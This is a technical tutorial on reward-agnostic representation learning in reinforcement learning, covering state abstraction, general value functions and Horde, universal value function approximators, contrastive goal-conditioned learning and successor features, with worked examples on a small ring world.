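# Reward-Agnostic Representation Learning for Agents That Serve Many Tasks

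## Tasks, rewards and what an agent can ignore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Most agents train on a single reward throughout. A chess program trains to win at chess, a warehouse robot trains to deliver parcels, and nothing in the training pushes either to learn about anything else. In reward-agnostic representation learning, the agent first learns about its surroundings without depending on one known reward, and it receives a task later. The representation is the internal description of the situation that the agent computes from its observations and uses to make decisions.

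The difficulty is that the task usually determines what is relevant. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a hiker returning to camp. The clouds shift, the breeze picks up and a bird flies by, but none of this matters for crossing the bridge ahead, so a map with six places on it is enough. A birdwatcher would need a different map of the same wood.

### The decision process and its vocabulary

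The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ (the possible configurations of the world), a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there.

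A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The return is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ of the rewards from some moment on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together by splitting the return into what comes now and what comes later:

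$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

For the best possible behaviour, the value of the best next action takes the place of $V^\pi$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ has no planning left to do. In each state it takes the action with the highest number.

Researchers in this field use "task" and "reward function" almost interchangeably. This usage rests on the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some received reward, which Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, named the reward hypothesis. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* assumes the hypothesis and adds that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment.

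A toy world makes these quantities concrete. Picture a robot on a ring of three cells, with a lamp that is either on or off. The robot can move one cell clockwise, stay where it is, or flip the lamp, and every action works every time. Three positions and two lamp settings make six states. Let the reward be "be in cell 3", which pays 1 for every step that begins in cell 3 and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that stays in cell 3 for ever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From cell 2 it has to take one unpaid step first, so the most it can get is 9, and from cell 1 it can get 8.1. The optimal Q-values are these:

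| Position | Move | Stay | Flip the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Cell 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cell 3 | 8.29 | 10 | 10 |

The table has no column for the state of the lamp because the lamp doesn't affect any of the entries. The six states can therefore be grouped into three classes, one for each cell. In the same ring under the reward "lamp on", the best return is 10 with the lamp on and 9 with it off, wherever the robot stands, so two classes are enough.

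### How far to merge

A state abstraction treats several states as one. Formally, it is a function $\phi$ from the states to a smaller set of abstract states. The hiker's map and the three-class version of the ring are both state abstractions. Whether it is safe to merge states depends on what one wants to preserve, and by the early 2000s researchers had proposed many criteria. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) put them in a common order. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the result, which covers five types of abstraction. Three of the five are enough to show the range.

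The most cautious is bisimulation, which preserves both rewards and dynamics. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out the conditions, states $s$ and $s'$ may share a class only if, for every action $a$,

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a) \ \text{ for every class } C.$$

Here $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is in class $C$. Each action must therefore give the same immediate reward from both states and the same probability of reaching each class, but it can lead to different individual states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a household example of a bisimulation that groups views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, ignoring the wallpaper.

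A looser rule preserves only the optimal Q-values. Two states merge if $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(s',a)$ for every action, even if what happens after each action differs. An even looser rule preserves only the optimal action, merging states if some single action is best in all of them, even if its value differs between them. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) places bisimulation at the fine end of the hierarchy and grouping by optimal action at the coarse end. Every bisimulation preserves the optimal Q-values, but a grouping that preserves them need not be a bisimulation. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends this ordering to agents that see only part of the state.

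The two tasks on the ring are too simple to fully distinguish the rules. A stranger reward does so by giving 1 in cell 3 with the lamp off, 0.9 in cell 2 with the lamp on, and 0 everywhere else. Bisimulation now merges no states, but the optimal-value rule still merges the two states of cell 1. With the lamp on, the robot can move to cell 2 and collect 0.9, but then has to spend a step turning the lamp off. With the lamp off, it gets nothing in cell 2 but reaches the state with reward 1 a step sooner. Both routes are worth exactly 8.1, and the other two actions are worth 7.29 in either state. The optimal-action rule puts all four states of cells 1 and 2 into one class, since moving is a best action in each of them.

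| Reward on the ring | Classes under bisimulation | Classes preserving optimal Q-values | Classes preserving the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in cell 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Lamp on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in cell 3 with lamp off, 0.9 in cell 2 with lamp on | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Merging states coarsely can keep an agent from finding an optimal policy. According to Walsh and colleagues, an agent that plans in the merged process still finds a policy that is optimal in the original one if states are merged by bisimulation or the optimal-value rule. Under the optimal-action rule, it can end up with a worse policy, and so can an agent that learns Q-values from experience. Their example is a grid world with four variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The optimal-value rule keeps X, Y and colour, which it needs because the reward for the action that changes the colour depends on the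 current colour. The optimal-action rule keeps only X, and planning with X alone fails, even though X is enough to express the optimal policy once it is known.

Large neural networks do not compute such classes explicitly, but the same rules describe which representations their training favours. Ni and colleagues sorted some twenty methods by the conditions that an ideal encoder (the part of the network that computes the representation) would satisfy under each. Agents that learn values directly from the reward fall under the optimal-value rule. So do classic model-based agents, because their value function does not share its representation with the model. DeepMDP, EfficientZero and TD-MPC also train the encoder to predict its own next output, which puts them under the bisimulation rule. Ni and colleagues list the planning system MuZero as unknown. The classification describes ideal encoders,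 so a real network may keep less information than its rule requires, or more than it needs. Still, ordinary training does not encourage an agent to keep information that has no effect on the returns of its one task.

### Taking the reward away

An MDP without its reward function and discount factor consists of states, actions and dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) call this a "controlled Markov process" in *General agents contain world models*, which is the established term, though "reward-free process" is plainer.

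Without a reward, the rules for merging states give little guidance. $Q^*$ and the optimal action are undefined. Bisimulation keeps only its transition condition, which a single class containing every state satisfies because every action leads back to that class. Ni and colleagues point out the same degenerate case for encoders, since an encoder that outputs a constant predicts its own next output perfectly.

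Without rewards, something else has to keep the representations of different states distinct. One option is to train the encoder to predict the agent's next observation, but it then keeps information about the wallpaper as well as the dishes. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead requires the abstract states to have the Markov property. Its method avoids collapse to a constant representation without learning a model that predicts the next state, and it works with or without rewards. Successor features, which predict the future separately from the reward, are another option.

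### When an abstraction looks alien

An alien abstraction is a grouping or feature that works for the learner but matches no concept that a person has or can easily form. The rules for merging states can produce many of these because they make no reference to human concepts. The optimal-value rule merges two states whenever certain sums are equal, which may have nothing to do with how the states look or what else an agent could do in them. Under the strange reward on the ring, the lamp matters in cells 2 and 3 but not in cell 1. The reason is easy to work out with six states, but with millions of camera images it may be too complicated to state in a sentence.

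*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by evhub, describes a conjecture by Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper until performance is roughly human, after which they stay crisp but become alien. Olah added in the comments that it seemed to him the Go program AlphaGo Zero must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could grasp them with effort. He called this wild speculation.

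DanielFilan, reviewing the post later, found the evidence thin. It rested on stronger image classifiers seeming to have more human-like concepts, and nobody could explain in detail how the networks built those concepts. He also noted that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from the network that holds it, just as neuroscientists struggle to read ordinary human concepts off the wiring of a brain. "Alien" here describes the concept itself, so failing to find a concept in a network doesn't prove that the concept is alien.

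*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) argues that an AI aimed at one particular task may form non-human abstractions because they serve that task better. According to the essay, this is less likely for everyday things such as dogs and chairs, since there may be no better way to sort them than by the features people use. It is more likely in theoretical science and for concepts invented for a purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would form without the game of chess. The essay supports these claims with examples rather than experiments, but the pawn is a fair illustration of how a reward shapes a representation.

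Chess also provides some evidence. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human examples, for concepts absent from human play. In one position, most players would continue with a rook capture on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen to prepare to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After four grandmasters studied positions of this kind, they found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. At least some unfamiliar concepts can therefore be learned, and how alien a concept is varies by degree and depends on the observer. However, the study favoured learnable concepts, because it kept only those that could first be taught to another AI agent, and its pupils were among the strongest players in the world. It remains unknown how much of AlphaZero's knowledge an ordinary club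 player, or a grandmaster, would be unable to learn.

### How many tasks count as many

"Many tasks" can mean several different things. In the narrowest sense, it means a finite list of rewards that the designer names in advance. If the list is "be in cell 3" and "lamp on", the robot already has to track both its position and whether the lamp is on. Some papers use "reward-agnostic" to mean only that an agent can handle a small list like this.

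A parametrised family is wider, and uses a rule to produce a reward or a goal for each setting of a parameter. The simplest family on the ring has six members, each of which gives a reward of 1 in one chosen state and 0 elsewhere. Richens and colleagues use a much richer family, in which a goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that may either repair a faulty machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

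The widest scope includes every bounded function of the state, which on the ring means any six numbers. Any such reward is a weighted sum of the six single-state rewards, but an agent that has mastered all six single-state goals may still not have an optimal policy ready for it. Suppose the reward is 1 in cell 1 with the lamp on and 0.95 in cell 2 with the lamp on. A robot that starts in cell 2 should stay there, for a return of 9.5, because going round to cell 1 would give it only about 9.05. A robot that starts in cell 1 should stay in cell 1. No policy that is optimal for a single-state goal stays in both places.

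Researchers therefore need to work out what these agents must keep as the scope widens from a list of rewards to a family to every bounded reward, and whether people can understand what the agents keep. On the ring, an agent keeps position and lamp, which are also what a person would mention in describing the place. A robot with a camera might also have to keep details that a person would probably leave out, such as the wallpaper.

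## One learner for many predictions and many goals

A value function predicts the discounted sum of future rewards, but the same kind of sum works equally well for other signals. A robot can learn to predict its battery voltage, the brightness of the room or the number of steps before it hits a wall, even before anyone gives it a task.

### General value functions

A prediction of this kind is a general value function (GVF), and its designer specifies three parts. The target policy $\pi$ is the behaviour that the prediction is about. The cumulant $C$ is the signal to add up. The continuation function $\gamma(s)$ replaces the fixed discount factor with a number between 0 and 1 for each state, which determines how much of the future beyond $s$ still counts. Where it is 0, the sum stops. The GVF is then

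$$v(s;\pi,C,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma(S_{t+j})\Big)\,C_{t+k+1}\ \Big|\ S_t=s\right],$$

where the product equals 1 for $k=0$. If $C$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is constant, this is the ordinary value function.

On the ring of three cells, let the policy be "always move", let $C$ be 1 on every step, and let $\gamma$ be 0 in cell 3 and 1 elsewhere. The GVF is then the number of moves until the robot arrives in cell 3, which is 2 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2. If the policy is "always stay" instead, the sum from cell 1 is infinite, so the policy, $C$ and $\gamma$ have to be chosen together.

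*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) defines GVFs with a fourth part, a separate terminal reward given when the prediction ends, but adding $(1-\gamma(s))$ times that reward to the cumulant has the same effect. Its example is a racer's spouse, who cares when the racer gets home for dinner, not when the race ends. Predictions of both times can use the same experience, because a continuation of 0 ends only the predicted sum, and the experience continues.

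They also argue that GVFs give a robot's knowledge a clear standard of truth. A prediction is accurate to the extent that it matches what happens when the robot follows the policy, and the robot can check this without human labels. A person can also tell from a GVF's three parts what it predicts, even if the weights that produce the number are hard to interpret.

### Horde: many predictors on one robot

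Horde is an architecture for learning many GVFs at once. Each GVF has its own small learner, which Sutton and colleagues call a demon. At every time step, all the demons receive the action the robot took, the probability with which it chose that action, and the same vector of features computed from its sensors. Each demon multiplies the features by its own weights to get a prediction, then adjusts the weights using its own policy, signal and continuation function.

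A robot can follow only one policy at a time, while the demons' target policies may all differ. When the robot drives randomly, its actions match a "drive forward" policy only at scattered moments. A demon with that policy would waste most of the data if it could learn only from runs that matched from start to finish. Off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from the behaviour of another, lets the demon learn from partial matches too. Horde's algorithm multiplies its record of earlier steps by $\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the target policy and $b$ is the policy the robot follows. If the robot takes an action that the target policy would never take, this ratio is 0, which erases the record, so later signals no longer affect what the demon learns about the steps before that action.

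The experiments used the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot built to withstand hours of driving into walls. One demon learned to predict the time until the robot reached an obstacle. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and its predictions adjusted when the researchers lifted the robot off the carpet and then put it on a wood floor.

A demon can also learn to act if its target policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value. Eight such demons learned from the same 100,000 steps of random spinning, and each became nearly optimal at maximising a different sensor reading. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight skills took about four times as much experience as learning one. After about eight and a half hours of random wandering, another demon could turn the robot around and drive it to a lamp.

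Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops, but their reported experiments use either one or eight. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011), a robot learned 2,160 predictions about 53 sensors and 487 features, at timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds, with most of the learning taking place within 30 minutes. All of these predictions concerned one wall-following policy, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of Horde's design.

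In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) had a robot learn predictions about policies it wasn't following. It learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, five policies and three timescales, while behaving randomly for 7.3 hours. To test the predictions, they interrupted the random behaviour every few seconds to follow one of the five policies and record what happened. The average error ended below the variance of the outcomes. This is better than always guessing the average outcome, which is a modest standard.

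They then scaled up to 1,000 predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies. These were too many to test by driving the robot, so they tracked an internal measure of learning progress instead. That measure can approach zero even when the features are too poor for accurate prediction, so the result is stronger evidence that the computation can keep up with a robot in real time than that all 1,000 predictions were accurate.

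### When the predictions are the state

Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they had little to offer on how a robot should use all these predictions. About a decade earlier, Littman, Sutton and Singh had proposed using predictions as the agent's state in *Predictive Representations of State*. When an agent cannot see the whole state of the world, the standard approach assumes a set of hidden states and tracks the probability of being in each. A predictive state representation instead consists entirely of predictions about what the agent could observe.

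A predictive state representation is built from tests, each of which is a sequence of actions paired with observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if their predictions are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they determine the prediction for every other test. The agent can then store these predictions instead of its history.

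Littman and colleagues illustrate this with five hidden positions in a row. The "float" action moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would run off an end. The "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 only when it resets while already at that end. The probability that a reset gives a 1 is 1 straight after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed length of recent history is enough to predict it exactly, because the last reset may lie further back. Two predictions are enough, though the rule for updating them is non-linear: the probability of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the probability if it floats once and then resets.

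Littman and colleagues prove that a representation with linear rules never needs more tests than the smallest standard model has hidden states. With $n$ hidden states, each test has a list of $n$ success probabilities, one for each state it could start from. At most $n$ such lists can be linearly independent, so every other test's list is a weighted sum of those, and applying the same weights to the predictions for those tests gives its prediction. The proof starts from a known model of the hidden states. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, later gave the first algorithm for learning these representations.

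This definition does not involve reward. The predictions determine the probability of everything the agent could observe, so they are sufficient for any reward that depends only on actions and observations. For the same reason, if the wallpaper is in the camera's view, the agent must keep track of it too. A hand-picked list of GVFs is not guaranteed to be sufficient for all of these rewards. If every signal and policy on the ring concerns only the robot's position, the agent can lose track of the lamp without any of its predictions getting worse.

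### One network for every goal

Horde keeps separate weights for every GVF, so what one demon learns about reaching a corner of a room doesn't help another learn to reach a spot beside it. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate demons with a single network. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) takes a state $s$ and a goal $g$ and returns $V(s,g)$, an estimate of the best achievable value for that goal. In most of the paper's experiments, a goal is itself a state. Entering it gives a reward of 1, and no later rewards count, so $V(s,g)$ is roughly the probability of reaching $g$ from $s$, discounted for the time it takes.

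The network they favour has two streams. One turns the state into a short vector $\phi(s)$, the other turns the goal into a vector $\psi(g)$, and the inner product of the two gives the value:

$$V(s,g)\approx\phi(s)^\top\psi(g).$$

Training begins with a table of known values that has a row for each state and a column for each goal (six of each for the ring). A standard factorisation method finds a short vector for each row and each column so that their inner products reproduce the known entries. One network then learns to compute the row vectors from descriptions of the states, and the other learns to compute the column vectors from descriptions of the goals. In the experiments, this was about ten times faster than training both networks directly on the values.

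An agent that learns from experience starts without this table. It can use Horde to learn values for a small set of goals and fill in the table from them. It can also skip the table and apply the Bellman equation with the goal as an extra input, moving $Q(s,a,g)$ towards $r_g+\gamma_g\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$ after each transition. Schaul and colleagues found that this second method was often unstable, and made it more stable by computing the value from the distance between the two vectors. The learned values generalised well if training covered about a quarter of the possible state–goal pairs, although the policies were not optimal.

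How well a UVFA handles unseen goals depends on how far they are from the training goals. In a small grid world with deadly lava, training on a random half of the goals gave useful values for the other half. A harder test used a grid of four rooms, with training goals in only three of them. Policies for goals in the fourth room scored 24%, where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a UVFA trained on 29 pellet locations produced plausible values for five others, though the only evidence is pictures of the values.

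Some of the learned vectors were easy to interpret. When Schaul and colleagues compressed the values of the four-room world to three numbers per state, one number seemed to separate the interior of the rooms from the corners, and the other two seemed to encode which room the agent was in. A person might describe the rooms in the same terms, but a world this simple has few other regularities to find. Producing good policies also took fewer numbers per state than representing the values accurately, just as grouping states by optimal action takes fewer classes than grouping them by optimal Q-values.

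### Learning from goals the agent missed

An untrained robot that has to reach the far side of a maze will almost never get there, so nearly every reward it receives is 0. Hindsight relabelling, the idea behind the 2017 method hindsight experience replay, addresses this by changing the goal after the attempt. Suppose a robot on the ring starts in cell 1 with the lamp off and has to reach cell 3 with the lamp on. It flips the lamp, moves once and stops in cell 2. These two actions receive no reward under the original goal, but they count as a success when the goal is changed to "cell 2, lamp on".

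The relabelled data is valid because the dynamics do not depend on the goal. A move from cell 1 leads to cell 2 whatever the robot was aiming for. But the robot was following a policy for a different goal, so the learner needs an off-policy method, as in Horde. Relabelling works less well when outcomes depend heavily on chance. The new goals are always ones that the robot did reach, so the learner can overestimate how reliably its actions lead to them.

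Contrastive goal-conditioned learning does without a reward altogether. The training data pairs a state and action with a state that came later in the same run, and also with states from other runs. The network learns to give the true later state a higher score than the others. In the original version of 2022, the score is an inner product of two learned vectors, as in a UVFA. If the network learns to tell true pairs from random ones as well as possible, the score becomes

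$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\log\frac{p^\pi(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Here $p^\pi(g\mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability of finding the agent in $g$ at some later time, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is in the data overall. For a fixed goal, $p(g)$ is the same for every action, so the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to $g$. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) notes that this discounted probability is exactly the Q-function for a reward given for reaching the goal. The paper's own version scores a pair by the distance between its two vectors instead of their inner product.

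### Deeper networks and harder mazes

Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, using shortcut connections between layers to keep training stable. The agents practised in simulation without demonstrations or rewards, and their score was how many of 1,000 time steps they spent near the goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times higher than four-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times higher in long mazes and over 50 times higher on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios are partly due to the four-layer networks' low scores, since the humanoid they controlled mostly fell over or threw itself towards the target.

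Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid controlled by a 16-layer network could walk upright to its goal, and one controlled by a 256-layer network learned to vault over a maze wall. Depth also changed the learned values. In a maze where the agent has to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridors. In learning to reach many goals in that maze, the deeper network had learned its layout, which a person would also use.

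To separate the effect of the network from that of the data, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow learner on the same experience, collected by a third agent. When the third agent was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the third agent was shallow and explored poorly, both learners did badly. In another test, the training goals were at most 3 units from the start and the test goals were up to 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest.

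These gains came from agents that gathered their own data. When Wang and colleagues trained on fixed datasets instead, they found little evidence that depth helped. Their datasets came from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals from recorded data alone. The benchmark has eight types of environment and 85 datasets, and it scores each method by how often the agent reaches five test goals. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the six methods tested. Implicit Q-learning estimates values with the Bellman equation, the quasimetric method treats travel time as a kind of distance, and the hierarchical method chooses subgoals on the way to the goal.

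| Task and data | Implicit Q-learning | Quasimetric | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long runs | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Moving point, large maze, long runs | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Moving point, large maze, short runs only | 31 | 84 | 0 | 13 |
| Moving point, maze with random teleporters | 24 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Robot arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
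| Robot arm, arranging four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method does well in every test. When the recorded data contains only short runs, an agent has to join several of them to cross the maze. The contrastive method then fails completely, because it estimates how likely the recorded behaviour was to reach a goal, and no recorded run went that far. The quasimetric method handles short runs but assumes that actions have predictable results. Its score drops from 86% to 4% in a maze of the same size where a teleporter may send the agent to a dead end. These scores come from the benchmark's original release, so newer methods may do better.

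### What a goal leaves out

In each of these systems, people chose the questions or goals in advance. Sutton and colleagues picked the sensors for their demons to predict. Schaul and colleagues defined the goals in Ms. Pac-Man by hand, using each pellet's position on the screen, and acknowledge that they sidestep the question of where goals come from. In Wang and colleagues' setting, a goal may specify only some parts of the state.

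This choice affects what the agent has to remember. Suppose a goal is a complete state, and an agent already in that state counts as having reached it. The value is then 1 in that state and at most $\gamma$ in any other, because reaching the goal takes at least one step. An agent with exact values for all such goals must therefore distinguish all states, even two that differ only in the wallpaper. If goals specify only a position, the agent can ignore the wallpaper, and it can ignore the lamp too unless the lamp affects how the robot moves. OGBench uses complete states as goals by default, but its designers also provide versions that reduce each goal to the relevant details, such as the robot's position in the maze.

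A UVFA can in principle take a description of any reward as its goal. But Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that it handles new tasks by interpolating between the task descriptions it has seen, so similar tasks need similar descriptions. Forward-backward representations, a later method, compute such descriptions from the reward itself. The theorem of Richens and colleagues on goal-conditioned agents extends the range of tasks to sequences of goals.

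Single-state goals cannot express many ordinary preferences, even for an agent that reaches them perfectly. OGBench's objective is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. A delivery robot trained this way takes the shortest route through a crowded corridor, even if its owner would accept a short delay to avoid bumping into people. Adding "nobody bumped" to the goal would turn this preference into an absolute requirement, and the robot might take a very long detour. A reward function can assign a penalty to each second and each bump, which lets the robot trade one off against the other. Some tasks also have no final state to reach, such as keeping a room warm without using too much energy.

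Current benchmarks barely test for this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) evaluates ordinary reward-maximising agents on variants of OGBench in which each reward represents one fixed goal and the episode ends when the agent reaches it.

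## Successor features and the separation of dynamics from reward

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot doubles the penalty for bumping into people. The corridor hasn't changed, so the robot's old policy would bump into people as often as before. But its value function is now wrong, because it was calculated with the old penalty. If the robot had instead stored the expected number of bumps and seconds, discounted for delay, it could multiply them by the new penalties and add the results to get the new values. The successor representation and successor features store predictions in this form.

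### Counting future visits

Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) introduced the successor representation. Dayan argued that what an agent learns about one state should carry over to another to the extent that the two lead to similar future states. For example, two spots on opposite sides of a wall are close together on a floor plan, but a robot may go on to very different places from each.

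For a fixed policy, the successor representation gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The matrix $P^k$ then gives the probabilities of being in each state after $k$ steps. A visit $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$, so the table of expected visits is

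$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

The first term of the series, the identity matrix $I$, counts the agent's presence in its starting state. Multiplying the series by $\gamma P$ gives the same series without this term, so $\gamma P M = M - I$, or $(I-\gamma P)M = I$.

If the reward depends only on the state, it is a vector $r$ with one entry per state. The expected reward after $k$ steps is $P^k r$, and adding up the discounted terms gives

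$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots = M r.$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the reward, which enters only through $r$.

Take the ring of three cells without its lamp, and let the robot always move clockwise, with a discount factor of 1/2. Starting in cell 1, it is in cell 1 at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, which gives $1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + \dots = 8/7$ discounted visits. It reaches cell 2 one step later each time, for 4/7 visits, and cell 3 one step after that, for 2/7. The other rows follow the same pattern:

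$$M = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 & 2\\ 2 & 8 & 4\\ 4 & 2 & 8\end{pmatrix}.$$

A reward of 7 in cell 3 gives values of 2, 4 and 8 for cells 1, 2 and 3. If the reward moves to cell 1, the values become 8, 2 and 4, which the robot can compute without further experience.

These counts include the starting state, as do those in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019). Some papers, such as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), count from the next state instead, which would make the first row 2/7, 8/7 and 4/7. Subtracting the starting visit and dividing by $\gamma$ converts these counts to that convention.

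An agent can learn $M$ without knowing $P$. After moving from $s$ to $s'$, it shifts row $s$ of its estimate towards one visit to $s$ plus $\gamma$ times row $s'$. Each column is therefore a general value function whose cumulant is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Some neuroscientists use $M$ as a model of maps in the brain. Forward-backward representations rely on the successor measure, which extends $M$ to continuous spaces.

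### From visits to features

A robot with a camera cannot keep a row and a column for every possible image. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features instead of states. A feature vector $\phi(s,a,s')$ describes a transition with $d$ numbers, such as whether the robot bumped into somebody or how much energy it used. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

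$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w.$$

The weight vector $w$ specifies the task. For example, a factory that makes the same goods every day would have fixed features and a new $w$ whenever prices changed.

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sums of the features when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Because the weights are the same at every step, they factor out of the sum:

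$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation, with a vector of features where the reward would be:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

Standard methods for learning values can also learn successor features. If $\phi$ has one entry per state, equal to 1 when the transition starts in that state, the result is the successor representation with a separate table for each first action.

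Take two features on the full ring, "in cell 3" and "lamp on". A robot that starts in cell 1 with the lamp on and always moves clockwise has successor features of 2/7 and 2. If the reward is 7 for being in cell 3 and 1 for having the lamp on, its value is $7 \times 2/7 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. If electricity becomes expensive and the lamp's weight changes to −1, the value drops to 0.

If the agent isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them by ordinary regression on example transitions and their rewards, without planning. In principle, the weighted sum can express any reward, because the reward itself could be one of the features. But the weighted sum becomes restrictive when the designer must fix the features before the tasks arrive. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) treats the choice of features as one of two fundamental questions for putting the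 method into practice.

### Combining policies the agent already has

With new weights, the agent can work out how well its old policies would do, but it still needs a policy for the new task. Barreto and colleagues derive one through generalised policy improvement. The agent evaluates all its old policies under the new reward and, in each state, takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them:

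$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Suppose the robot on the lampless ring knows two policies, "always clockwise" and "always stay". The reward is 7 in cell 3 and the discount factor is again 1/2. The table gives the return for taking each first action and then following each policy.

| Cell and first action | Then always clockwise | Then always stay | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
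| Cell 1, move | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2, move | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Cell 2, stay | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell 3, move | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Cell 3, stay | 11 | 14 | 14 |

The combined policy moves in cells 1 and 2 and stays in cell 3. Its values are 3.5, 7 and 14, which are the best possible. From cell 1, "always clockwise" earns only 2 and "always stay" earns nothing.

By the theorem, the new policy is at least as good as every old one from every state. If the robot takes the action with the highest number and then keeps following the old policy that gave that number, its return is at least as high as any old policy's. If it chooses again in the next state, the best option there is worth at least as much as continuing with the old policy. The same is true at every later step, so choosing again never lowers the return. In the example, it raises the return for starting in cell 1 from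 2 to 3.5.

Real agents have only estimates of these values. If no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, Barreto and colleagues prove that

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

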